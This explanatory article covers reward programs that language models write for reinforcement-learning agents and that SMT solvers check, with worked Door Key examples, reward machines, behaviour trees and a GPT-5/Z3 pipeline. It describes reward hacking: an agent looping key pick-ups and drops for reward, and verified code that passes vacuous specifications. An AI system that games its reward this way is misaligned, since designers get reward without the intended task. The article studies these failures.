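# Reward programs written by language models and checked by solvers: can they be trusted to train agents?

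## Reward functions, formal specifications and solvers

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that someone has to program the reward, even when the agent is a robot in the physical world. The reward program is the code or logical structure that computes the reward during training.

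Engineers used to write reward programs by hand, but since 2023 language models have also written them from plain descriptions of the task. Some newer pipelines check the draft with a solver before training. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. It searches for cases in which the draft breaks stated rules, and the language model then repairs the draft. Most of this work concerns agents in grid worlds and simulated robots, though researchers also reward language models for producing code that passes a formal verifier. In both settings, the stated rules may miss what people wanted, and then it is unclear how useful it is to pass the check.

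### An agent, a key and a door

In the Door Key task from MiniGrid, a collection of simple test environments, a wall with a locked door divides an eight-by-eight grid. The agent and a key are on one side, and a goal tile is on the other. The agent must fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens and closes the door) and done.

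The state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the agent is, which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is locked. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The function r gives the reward for moving from one state to another by a given action, and p gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

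The last symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for a policy with the highest expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1, everything else pays 0, and γ is 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal on its twentieth action has a return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83. One that dawdles and arrives on its fortieth gets about 0.68. The discount alone therefore favours the shorter route.

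A reward of this kind is hard to misread but also hard to learn from. The Farama Foundation's official documentation page, *Door Key*, describes the task as difficult for classical reinforcement learning algorithms because the reward is sparse, meaning that the agent rarely receives it. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so the chance that it produces any particular sequence of twenty actions is one in 7²⁰, or roughly one in 80 quadrillion. The odds of reaching the goal are far better than that because many sequences lead there, but every one of them must include picking up the key while facing it and toggling the door while facing it with the key in hand. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every attempt returns zero, whether the agent got as far as the door or spun in a corner.

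### Where intermediate rewards go wrong

The obvious remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn a task whose final reward is rare. Suppose the program gives 0.5 for picking up the key, 0.5 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also subtracts 0.2 for dropping the key, to discourage the agent from throwing it away.

*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) uses this same task to show how a reward function can go wrong. If the penalty for dropping the key is smaller than the reward for picking it up, the agent can repeat both actions without going near the door. With the numbers above, each round of picking up and dropping nets about 0.3. Ten rounds, or twenty actions, bring a discounted return of about 2.8, and repeating the loop forever would bring about 15. Completing the task directly brings less than 2. The loop is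 therefore the better policy under the reward as written, and a more capable learning algorithm will only find it sooner.

Simply making the penalties large isn't safe either. Zhou and Li also consider a penalty for closing the door, which is pointless and wastes time. If the penalty is too high, an agent early in training, which still toggles things at random, may learn to avoid the door permanently.

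These errors occur in a program with only four numbers, written for a simple task. Real reward programs for robots combine distances, angles and speeds, and people tune them by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Potential-based shaping is mathematically safer because it adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best, but much reward code does not use it.

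### Language models as authors of reward code

In Zhou and Li's earlier method, which uses no language model, an engineer writes the outline of the reward program but leaves the numbers blank, and an algorithm infers them from expert demonstrations. The engineer can also impose constraints, for instance that no reward may exceed the one for reaching the goal. Two systems from 2023 instead used GPT-4 to write the whole program.

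*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a one-sentence goal, such as pushing a chair to a marked position, and a compact description of the simulated environment written as Python-style classes. The model returned code that gives the agent a reward at every step. The system then ran the code and sent error messages back to the model for correction, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. This catches errors such as crashes and mismatched matrices, but it can't show whether the code rewards the right behavior. To address that, people watched videos of the trained agent and typed what was wrong, and the model revised the code. Without human feedback, agents trained on the generated code did as well as or better than agents trained on expert-written rewards in 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks.

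Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, normally works without a human in the loop. It gives a language model the environment's source code and asks for sixteen reward programs. It trains an agent on each program that runs and scores the agent with a fitness function, a separate measure of task success. It then returns the best program to the model, with a short text on how each component of the reward changed during training, and the model writes sixteen more. Each environment gets five independent searches of five rounds, for a total of 400 drafts. Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

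Eureka judges a reward program by training agents on it, without proving anything about the program. This evidence is arguably the most relevant there is, but it has two limits. First, the score reflects only what those agents did, so a loophole that none of them exploited during the search does not affect it. Second, the method needs an existing fitness function that measures success correctly, which the benchmark supplied for its own tasks. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) still lists reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend, as the safety weakness of this family of methods.

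A solver can also test a reward program without a training run. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) places a solver between the language model and the agent for tasks including a harder variant of Door Key. The solver needs each task written in symbols rather than as a plain-English instruction such as "fetch the key".

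### Propositions and reward machines

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment. Three are enough for the grid: *key* (the agent is holding the key), *open* (the door is open) and *goal* (the agent is on the goal tile). The labelling function is the code or model that determines which of them are true in a given state. If the agent is standing in the open doorway and holding the key, the function returns {key, open}.

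In a grid, the labelling function looks up a few cells in memory. Labelling camera images is much harder, and everything built on the propositions depends on it. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent without a labelling function to an employee told to "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*".

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads these labels and gives reward as it moves between its own states. Toro Icarte and colleagues define its simple form as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is a set of terminal states that end the task. The functions δᵤ and δᵣ both take the current machine state and the set of propositions that are currently true. δᵤ returns the next machine state, and δᵣ returns the reward as a number.

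For the key, the door and the goal, three working states and one terminal state will do:

- The machine starts in u₀, "no key yet". When *key* becomes true it pays 0.5 and moves to u₁.
- In u₁, "key found", it waits for *open*. When the door opens it pays 0.5 and moves to u₂.
- In u₂, "door opened", it waits for *goal*. When the agent reaches the tile it pays 1 and stops.
- On any other input it stays where it is and pays nothing.

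If the agent again tries to exploit the reward by picking up the key, dropping it and picking it up again, the labels are {key}, { }, {key}. The first label moves the machine to u₁ and gives a reward of 0.5. The other two leave it in u₁ and give no reward. The loop no longer earns extra reward, even without a penalty for dropping the key, because the machine rewards each stage only once.

With a reward machine, the reward no longer depends on the grid alone. Picking up a key can earn a reward of 0.5 or nothing in situations that look identical, depending on what happened earlier, so the reward is non-Markovian with respect to the grid. Toro Icarte and colleagues restore the Markov property by letting the agent see the machine's state too. The policy then chooses actions based on the pair ⟨s, u⟩, and standard learning methods apply again. They also note that a reward machine, because it has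 finitely many states, can handle sequences, loops and conditions but cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a cell.

A limitation that matters more for the grid is that state u₁ records only that the agent once had the key, not whether it still has it. If the agent drops the key, the machine stays in u₁ even though the agent can no longer open the door. A designer can add an edge from u₁ back to u₀ for a dropped key, provided that edge subtracts the reward given by the forward one, but each such case needs its own edge.

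### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees deal with setbacks differently. A behaviour tree is a tree of conditions and actions that the system re-evaluates at every step to select what is active. Game programmers developed behaviour trees to control computer-played characters, and roboticists later adopted them.

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) gives the standard account of how a behavior tree runs. At regular intervals the root sends a signal, called a tick, down the tree. Each node that receives the tick returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent. The leaves are either conditions, which test a proposition and so never return Running, or actions, which do something. Inner nodes decide where the tick goes next. A Sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first that returns Failure or Running. A Fallback node uses the same order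 but moves on to the next child only if the previous one fails.

For the grid, put a Sequence at the root with three Fallback nodes below it:

1. "Holding the key?", otherwise fetch the key.
2. "Door open?", otherwise open the door.
3. "On the goal?", otherwise go to the goal.

At the first tick, the condition "Holding the key?" fails, so the tick passes to the action that fetches the key. That action reports Running, and nothing further right receives a tick. Once the agent has the key, the first Fallback succeeds and the tick moves on to the door. If the agent then drops the key, the condition fails on the next tick and the fetching action runs again, without anyone having to define a transition for that case. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) likewise notes that a tree begins each tick at the root, whereas a state machine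 continues from its previous state.

Re-evaluation can cause errors of its own, as in the tree above. If the agent opens the door, puts down the key and walks towards the goal, "Holding the key?" fails at the next tick, and the tree sends the agent back to fetch a key it no longer needs. Adding "Door open?" as a second condition in the first Fallback, before the fetching action, fixes this. Such a tree ordinarily chooses actions, but Potteiger and colleagues attach rewards to its leaves so that it can provide them to a learning agent as well.

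### Always, eventually, until

Reward machines specify what reward the agent receives, and behaviour trees specify what it does next. Checking them also calls for statements about whole runs, such as that the door never opens before the agent has the key. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, can express such statements. Each formula is true or false of a trace, which is the sequence of label sets that the labelling function produces as the agent moves.

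The three main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always φ" holds if φ is true at every step. "Eventually φ" holds if φ is true now or at some later step. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. "Until" is enough to define the other two, since "eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not (eventually not φ)".

The word "until" is stricter here than in everyday English. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) explain in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that "not *a* until *b*" requires *b* to occur eventually. So a run in which the agent never picks up the key violates "not *open* until *key*", even if the door stays shut throughout.

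Small differences in wording can change which behaviour a formula accepts. The formula "always (*open* implies *key*)" requires the agent to hold the key whenever the door is open, although it looks like another way of saying that the agent needs the key to open the door. It therefore rejects an agent that walks through and puts the key down while the door is still open. It also accepts an agent that never moves, because the door never opens. A fair statement of the task would be "(not *open* until *key*) and (not *goal* until *open*) and eventually *goal*". The last clause is needed because the second guarantees that the door opens, but not that the agent reaches the goal.

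A formula like this is a specification, a formal statement of required behaviour. Giuri and colleagues use specifications to compute reward. They translate the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress through the task, and reward the agent when the automaton reaches an accepting state. The pipelines with a solver instead use a specification to check a reward program that something else has written. In both cases, the logic describes infinite traces, but episodes in a grid end. An episode that ends without reaching the goal doesn't refute "eventually *goal*", since the agent might have got there later. A practical check therefore has to set a horizon, a number of steps within which the required event must happen.

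### What a solver does

SAT solvers handle formulas built from true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle integers, real numbers, arrays and other data. Microsoft's Z3 is a widely used SMT solver. Given a formula, an SMT solver returns "satisfiable" with an assignment of values that makes the formula true, "unsatisfiable" if no such assignment exists, or "unknown" if it cannot determine which.

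People who use solvers for checking mostly want to know whether a rule holds in every case, so they have the solver look for an exception. To test "whenever A, then B", they ask the solver for a case with A and not B. Lecture slides from UMass do this with the claim that any number above 10 is also above 20. The query is "x > 10 and not x > 20", and 11 satisfies it, so 11 is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the required property fails. If the query had been unsatisfiable, the claim would have been proved for every number.

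In the grid, take the rule "whenever the door goes from locked to open, the agent is holding the key". The solver first needs an environment model, a symbolic description of how the agent's world changes. One line of it might read: a locked door opens in one step only if the action is toggle, the agent faces the door, and *key* is true. The query then joins three parts:

- the environment model;
- A: the door is locked before the step and open after it;
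- not B: *key* is false before the step.

The query is unsatisfiable because, under the model, A forces *key* to be true and the third part requires it to be false. If the model's writer had forgotten the condition about the key, the same query would be satisfiable. The solver would return an example in which an empty-handed agent faces the door, toggles it and walks in, although the real grid had not changed. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such case exists within the model, and a gap in the model can produce a false alarm, as here, or hide a real fault.

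A solver can check longer behaviour in the same way, using a separate copy of every variable for each time step and an environment model that links each copy to the next. This is enough to find the key-dropping loop before any agent trains on the reward program. The hand-written program from earlier gives 0.5 for each pick-up and subtracts 0.2 for each drop. The query is whether a thirteen-step run that starts in front of the key can collect more than 2 in undiscounted reward, the total for doing the task properly, without ever reaching the goal. It is satisfiable, because seven pick-ups and six drops give 3.5 minus 1.2, or 2.3. If the reward machine replaces the program, the query is unsatisfiable for any number of steps, because the machine never gives more than 1 in total unless the agent reaches the goal.

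### Satisfying a specification and capturing what people wanted

That last result depends on someone having thought to ask about runs that never reach the goal. A solver compares formal objects (a reward program, a specification, an environment model), so it cannot check whether they match what people wanted. A specification is faithful if it accepts the behaviour people intended and rejects the rest. An unfaithful one can be too strict, too loose or both. "Always (*open* implies *key*)" is too strict because it rejects an agent that sensibly leaves the key behind, and too loose because it accepts an agent that stands still.

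Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, give an example where a language model wrote the constraints. Three people want to meet. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex only on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's first draft for Z3 required each person to be free on at least one of their two days and asked for a day when all three were free. It left out that David is not free on Wednesday or Thursday, and the matching facts about Emma and Alex. The solver could therefore choose Wednesday and satisfy every constraint, even though David and Alex are unavailable that day. Zhang and colleagues use a correction step to add the missing constraints, which works because the draft can be compared with the English request, and the request states the facts outright.

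The instruction itself is often incomplete. One Text2Reward task was to make a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, lie down. In the main tests, Xie and colleagues judged from video that it did so in 98 of 100 trials. The instruction did not specify which way up the robot should be. When a user saw a trained Ant lying the wrong way up, they said that its torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and the language model rewrote the reward to match.

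## How a solver checks and repairs a generated reward program

In the Ant example, a person saw the mistake only after the robot had trained. A pipeline that Potteiger and colleagues described in May 2026 checks for mistakes before training starts. GPT-5 writes the logical formulas that determine when the agent earns a reward, the solver Z3 checks them against five properties, and GPT-5 rewrites any that fail.

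The hardest test is LockedRoom, which is similar to Door Key but uses a larger, 19-by-19 grid. The agent has 190 steps to fetch a key from one of six rooms, unlock the door of another room and reach the goal. The instruction has blanks for three colours (the key, the room that holds it and the locked door), and filling them in produces 36 variants of the task, which together are called a task space. One reward program has to work for all 36, so the formulas refer to the door of the colour given in the instruction rather than to, say, the red door.

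GPT-5 receives the instruction with its blanks, the available actions, the variables that describe the grid, and an empty template for a behaviour tree. It first splits the task into subtasks. For LockedRoom it chose four: open the door to the key's room, pick up the key, unlock the locked door, and reach the goal. For each subtask it then writes four things:

- a completion formula, ψ, which is true when the subtask is done;
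- a proximity formula, φ, which is true when the agent is near the object it needs;
- an action mask for approaching the object;
- an action mask for handling it.

An action mask lists the actions the agent may choose from at a given moment. At the first door, the approach mask allows turning left, turning right and moving forward. The handling mask replaces moving forward with toggling, so an agent that has reached the door can't move away from it.

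### How the tree pays

The template, which Potteiger and colleagues call a masking reward behaviour tree, is much like the earlier Door Key tree with rewards attached. Its root is a Sequence with one Fallback for each subtask. Each Fallback first ticks a leaf that tests the subtask's completion formula. If that leaf fails, the Fallback ticks a Sequence of two leaves, one for approaching the object and one for handling it.

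Each leaf is a small reward machine whose states are Success, Running and Failure. It gives a reward when its formula turns true and subtracts a penalty when the formula turns false again. The handling leaf's formula is the constant "false", so it never gives a reward or penalty and only supplies its mask. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards and penalties from the ticked leaves, and the last leaf ticked sets the mask.

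Suppose the agent starts some way from the door to the key's room. The completion leaf fails because the door is shut, and the approach leaf returns Running, so the agent may only turn and walk. When the agent gets next to the door, the proximity formula becomes true. The approach leaf gives its reward and returns Success, the tick moves on to the handling leaf, and the agent may now toggle. Once the door opens, the completion leaf gives its reward too, and the root moves on to the key.

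Leaves that don't receive a tick keep their old state. Once the first door is open, the tick no longer reaches the leaf that measures the agent's distance to the door, so the agent loses no reward by walking away. But the completion leaf for the key still receives a tick at every step. If the agent drops the key, that leaf subtracts its penalty and the tick goes back to the approach and handling leaves. The agent then has to pick up the key again to earn the reward back.

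A reward machine could give rewards in the same way, but it would need an edge for every setback, like the extra edge for a dropped key in the earlier example. For three subtasks, the tree has 16 nodes, and its leaves contain 18 machine states and 36 edges. A hierarchical reward machine with comparable rewards is smaller, with 13 states and 24 edges, but adding a subtask to it requires edges back to all the earlier ones. Adding a subtask to the tree requires only another branch.

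### Five properties

Z3 needs a model of the environment to check anything. Potteiger and colleagues built one that matches the real rules for the grid tasks, but used a simplified one for a simulated robot arm. The check covers runs of 25 steps.

In the table below, τ is any run that the model allows and m is any variant of the task. ψᵢ(t) and φᵢ(t) are the completion and proximity formulas of subtask i at step t, and g is true if the whole task is complete at the last step. The symbol ⋁ₜ means "at some step", ⋀ₜ means "at every step", ⋀ᵢ means "for every subtask", and ∃ᴺ means that N different runs exist.

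| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completion correctness | ∀τ, m: g ⇒ ⋁ₜ ψᵢ(t) | If the whole task is complete at the end, the subtask was complete at some point. |
| Completion non-triviality | ∃ᴺ τ, m: ⋀ₜ ¬ψᵢ(t) | In N runs, the subtask is never complete. |
| Proximity correctness | ∀τ, m: ⋀ₜ [(¬ψᵢ(t) ∧ ψᵢ(t+1)) ⇒ φᵢ(t)] | Just before the subtask becomes complete, the agent is near the object. |
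| Proximity non-triviality | ∃ᴺ τ, m: ⋀ₜ ¬φᵢ(t) | In N runs, the agent is never near the object. |
| Persistence | ∃ᴺ τ, m: g ⇒ ⋀ₜ ⋀ᵢ [ψᵢ(t) ⇒ ψᵢ(t+1)] | In N runs that complete the task, every subtask stays complete once it is done. |

Completion correctness catches formulas that are too strict. If an agent can finish the whole task while the formula for "pick up the key" stays false, the formula doesn't cover some way of picking up the key, and its leaf will never reward the agent for using it. A formula that is always true would pass this check vacuously, meaning for a trivial reason, but the non-triviality check rejects it because it is never false.

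Proximity correctness preserves the order of events in the tree. The handling leaf receives a tick only when the agent counts as near, so the agent must be near the object on the step before it completes the subtask. As before, a formula that is always true would pass, so a non-triviality check guards against it.

Persistence concerns all the subtasks together. To collect the maximum reward, the agent must be able to finish every subtask without undoing an earlier one, so Z3 searches for runs in which this happens, and finding some is enough. The Door Key tree that sent the agent back for a key it no longer needed would pass, since the agent could hold the key all the way to the goal.

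Any run that never finishes the task satisfies the printed formula for this property, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. Z3 rejected one of GPT-5's drafts on persistence, so the query it ran must also have required the task to be complete.

For the two "for all" properties, which concern correctness, Z3 searches for an exception, as with the locked door earlier, so "unsatisfiable" means that the formula has passed. For the three "N runs exist" properties, it searches for examples, so "unsatisfiable" means that the formula has failed. After each example, the pipeline prevents Z3 from reusing that starting state, so the N runs all begin differently.

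LockedRoom needs 17 checks, four for each of its four subtasks and one for persistence. The slowest check in any task space took 476 seconds (about eight minutes) and was for DroneSupplier, where the agent fetches a key from one of six boxes and opens one of six doors. The checks on the final formulas took about 28 minutes in total for each of LockedRoom and DroneSupplier, which have many more variants to cover than Door Key, where they took only three minutes. A check that ran past fifteen minutes without finding a counterexample would have counted as a pass, but none ran that long.

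Potteiger and colleagues also told GPT-5 not to use Manhattan or Euclidean distances in its formulas, because these can make Z3 much slower when positions are continuous. However, the published proximity formula for LockedRoom uses a Manhattan distance.

All five properties apply only to the formulas, so they don't cover the action masks, the sizes of the rewards and penalties, or the tree around the leaves, which the template fixes in advance. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, present a tool that checks whole trees, but those trees choose actions instead of giving rewards. The user writes the tree, its environment and some temporal-logic specifications in one file, and a model checker either confirms each specification or returns a counterexample. When they rebuilt a drone controller from earlier work on another tool, the check found a previously unreported violation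 of its battery-priority rule.

The sizes of the rewards can also come from the specification. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) put temporal-logic formulas at the leaves of a tree and compute a score for each run. The score is positive if the run satisfies the tree and negative if it violates it, and its size gives the margin. The agent's main reward at each step is the discounted change in this score. Over a whole run the intermediate scores cancel out, leaving the discounted final score minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. The agent also receives a separate penalty for breaking safety rules. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use this to prove that a policy's expected return puts a lower bound on its probability of satisfying the tree. Their method takes the tree as given, so whether the rewards can be trusted depends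 on whether the tree faithfully describes the intended task.

### Two repairs

When a check fails, GPT-5 receives a debug prompt with the faulty formula and a description of the failure. For the two correctness properties, the prompt also includes the counterexample, which is a run and the task variant in which it occurs. For persistence, the prompt names only the first subtask whose formula doesn't stay true. It can't include an example, because the solver has found that no acceptable run exists.

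One of the two repairs that Potteiger and colleagues describe was of this kind. GPT-5's first completion formula for opening the door to the key's room was that the door's state is "open". Z3 could not find a run that finished the task and kept this formula true. This was because the environment model gives the value −1 to any object that is missing or hidden, and an agent standing in a doorway hides the door. The agent has to walk through that doorway to get the key, and when it does, the door's state changes from "open" to −1 and the formula becomes false. After the debug prompt, GPT-5 changed the formula to "open or −1".

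Potteiger and colleagues don't report what the first draft would have done in training, but we can work it out from the template. On entering the doorway, the agent would have received a penalty for a step it can't avoid. With masks, it might also have got stuck. The published proximity formula counts a hidden door as nearby. If the first draft used the same formula, the tick would have gone on to the handling leaf, whose mask allows turning and toggling but not moving forward. The agent would then have stayed in the doorway until its 190 steps ran out.

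The repaired formula would also count a door that doesn't exist as open. This is harmless in LockedRoom, where the door always exists, but it could matter if someone reused the formula elsewhere.

The other repair was for PickAndPlace2, in which a simulated gripper moves a block to one of two targets. The task is complete when the block is within 5 cm of the right target. Z3 found a run in which the block reached the target before the agent counted as near, which violates proximity correctness. Presumably the distance threshold was so small that a single movement could carry the block past it. GPT-5 fixed this by increasing the distance thresholds. This mistake looks less harmful than the doorway one, because the agent would have missed the reward for approaching but still received the one for completing the subtask.

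Raising a threshold always makes proximity correctness easier to satisfy, and a large enough threshold would satisfy it vacuously. The non-triviality check limits how far the model can raise the threshold, because it requires some runs in which the formula stays false, and a threshold that covers everywhere the agent can be leaves no such runs.

Other repair loops give some evidence on how much the counterexample itself helps. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), language models answered questions about what a machine must do in a given situation, and Z3 searched for cases in which the answer was wrong. The models did 18.5 points better when they received the concrete case along with the violated requirements than when they received the requirements alone.

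Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, found less benefit from details of the failure alone. They tested two small models on 50 text games. Feedback that gave the location of the failure and the value the checker found there was hardly better than a raw error message. When the feedback also listed the permitted alternatives, success rose by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other. The debug prompts for the reward tree, as described, contain no such list. But GPT-5 is a much stronger model, and in the doorway case it found the right fix even without a counterexample.

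### Training results

Potteiger and colleagues trained agents on five task spaces: Door Key on a 16-by-16 grid, LockedRoom, DroneSupplier, PickAndPlace2 and a simpler, one-target version of PickAndPlace2. Each had a deterministic version and a random one. In the random version of the grid tasks, a key the agent has picked up has a 5% chance of falling into a neighbouring cell. In the random version of the robot tasks, the gripper has a 5% chance of opening by itself. If the key's 5% chance applies at every step, an agent that has to carry it for twenty steps will avoid dropping it only about 36% of the time.

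That made ten experiments, each with four random seeds and four kinds of reward:

- Task pays only when the whole task is complete.
- Procedure adds a reward for each subtask, but pays it only once and doesn't go back after a setback.
- RBT uses the tree's rewards and penalties without the masks.
- MRBT uses the tree with the masks.

With the Task reward alone, agents almost never succeeded in any experiment. In LockedRoom, MRBT averaged at least 80% success, while the variants without masks stayed at 70% or below. In PickAndPlace2, Procedure almost never succeeded but both versions of the tree passed 60%, so the ability to go back after a setback mattered most there. RBT sometimes did better than MRBT on that task. Potteiger and colleagues attribute this to masks that steer the agent away from better solutions, though the two methods' spreads across the four seeds overlap.

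They also transferred the DroneSupplier agents to AirSim, a realistic quadcopter simulator. The DroneSupplier grid is a map of an AirSim neighbourhood, with a wall wherever something stands taller than five metres. AirSim has no way to pick things up, so only the flying took place there, and the handling of boxes, keys and doors stayed in the grid. The success rates over 100 episodes were as follows:

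| Reward | Deterministic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Procedure | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| RBT | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| MRBT | 0.97 | 0.94 |

MRBT is clearly the most reliable, but the middle rows are strange. Procedure did far better when keys could fall at random than when they couldn't. RBT's success rate halved in the random version, even though the tree's backtracking is meant to recover from dropped keys. Potteiger and colleagues explain neither result. Differences this large suggest that the policies varied a lot for reasons other than the reward, so the gap between Procedure and RBT is weak evidence about which reward is better.

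### Checked and unchecked drafts

These results show what subtask rewards, backtracking and masks contribute, but not what the solver's checks contribute. Procedure, RBT and MRBT all use the same formulas, which had already passed Z3's checks, and Task uses no subtask formulas. Measuring the checks' contribution would require also training agents on GPT-5's first drafts, such as the LockedRoom tree with the doorway error. It would also help to know how often the first drafts are wrong, but Potteiger and colleagues describe two failures without giving a rate.

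In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-4-31B wrote ten reward machines for each of twelve tasks. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to an expert's version on every possible sequence of labels. The other six were malformed, so a simple format check would have caught them. After that check, a solver would have found no further errors unless the experts had made mistakes too.

A solver may still be useful for reward trees, because the two models had different tasks. Gemma built its machines from propositions such as "drawer open", and in a separate step it used images to decide when these were true. GPT-5 had to define "the door is open" and "the agent is near" using the environment model's variables, and both of its reported mistakes were in those definitions. Parac and colleagues trained their agents on the expert-written machines, so they don't compare training on checked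 and unchecked rewards either.

When a first draft fails, asking the model for another may be enough. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) tests this with plans written by a language model as lists of rules. On randomly generated grids, new drafts were hardly better than the first, and the improvement came from feedback. On other families of problems, new drafts closed most of the gap between first drafts and plans revised with feedback. A fair test of solver feedback on reward programs would therefore need to compare it with repeated drafting as well as with a single draft.

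Feedback and repair can substantially increase the number of systems verified. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes mathematical certificates for 105 systems, and an SMT solver and the proof checker Lean try to verify them. One attempt per system verified 63, while the full loop, with feedback and proof repair, verified 81. A version with SMT feedback but without Lean verified only 57, so the result depends heavily on what the checker can prove. These counts measure only whether certificates pass the check, and they give little evidence about whether a reward program that passes would train a better agent.

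*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) measures completed tasks instead. Its language models write plans for systems with several physical components, and software then tries to build a controller for each plan. With GPT-5, checking the plan before building the controller raised the success rate by 14.3 percentage points, and the full system reached 87.9%. No agent learns from a reward in this experiment, but the result suggests that an early check can improve the final behaviour.

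The closest study to a training comparison is *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They had language models generate 500 practice websites for software agents, with tasks and conditions for success. The raw drafts averaged 12.4 defects per site, such as broken links, contradictory data and missing buttons. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share of tasks that could be completed from 48.6% to 94.8%. Agents trained on the checked sites were stronger, and the improvement carried over to three established web benchmarks.

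In that experiment, though, the repairs changed both the practice environment and the conditions for reward. More than half of the original tasks were impossible, so no reward could have taught an agent to complete them. The checks also combine fixed rules, such as that every page must be reachable, with verifiers that assess the content and output a confidence level, and they don't use an SMT solver. The result makes it plausible that checking a reward program helps, but it can't show how much a solver would add when the environment already works.

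*RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks generated reward programs with short training runs. It copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compares the results. Early in training, the rankings were unreliable because the agent was too weak to reach the situations in which the rewards differ. On a robot task with a cabinet, agents trained from the start on the later-stage reward from one generated set reached an average peak success rate of 0.21. Starting with an easier reward and then switching raised this to 0.64. With another set of generated rewards, the same schedule only raised it from 0.15 to 0.21. A reward's usefulness therefore depends partly on the agent's current skill, which none of the five properties Z3 checks takes into account.

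## What a passed check proves and what it leaves open

When Z3 accepts a set of formulas, it has proved five statements about them in one model of the environment. To conclude that the reward is fit to train on, a designer also has to assume that:

1. the five properties express what the designer wanted from the formulas;
2. none of them holds for a trivial reason;
3. 25 steps are enough for any fault to show;
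4. the solver finished every check;
5. the environment model matches the environment in which the agent trains;
6. the checks cover everything that affects training.

Potteiger and colleagues describe their pipeline in enough detail to test each assumption. The solver finished every check, but no check covers the action masks, and a mask can make the task impossible even when every formula has passed.

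### What the properties require

As printed, the persistence property accepts runs that never finish the task. The query that Z3 ran must have been stricter, but even that query proves only that some good runs exist. It computes no rewards and doesn't compare good runs with bad ones, although Potteiger and colleagues call the property "non-regressive maximal reward". A tree that penalized dropping the key too little, as in Zhou and Li's example, would still pass all five checks.

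A larger gap is that no property requires a formula to be true only when the condition it stands for holds. The formula for "key acquired" must be true at some point in every successful run and false throughout N other runs, but it can still be true when the agent doesn't have the key. To rule this out, the designer would need a separate definition of having the key, and GPT-5's formula was supposed to supply that definition.

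Researchers who use language models to write verified code have run into the same gap. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition, the statement that must be true when the program returns, is named MaxCorrect but accepts any non-negative number. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still passes verification.

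In one pipeline, every verified program has a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification, yet 11.5% of the verified samples on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. A faulty test or compiler could explain some of these failures, but the proofs did not guarantee the intended behaviour.

### Passing for a trivial reason

Hardware engineers have worried about vacuous passes since the 1990s. The standard example is the rule "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which a system satisfies if it never produces a request.

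Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) describe the usual test in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*. If the formula still holds no matter what other formula replaces one of its parts, that part contributed nothing to the pass. When the part occurs only once, it is enough to replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the rule harder to satisfy. For example, replacing "eventually followed by an acknowledgment" with "false" turns the rule into "there is never a request". If the system satisfies this too, the original pass was vacuous. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe a vacuous property as one that an engineer can strengthen without making it fail.

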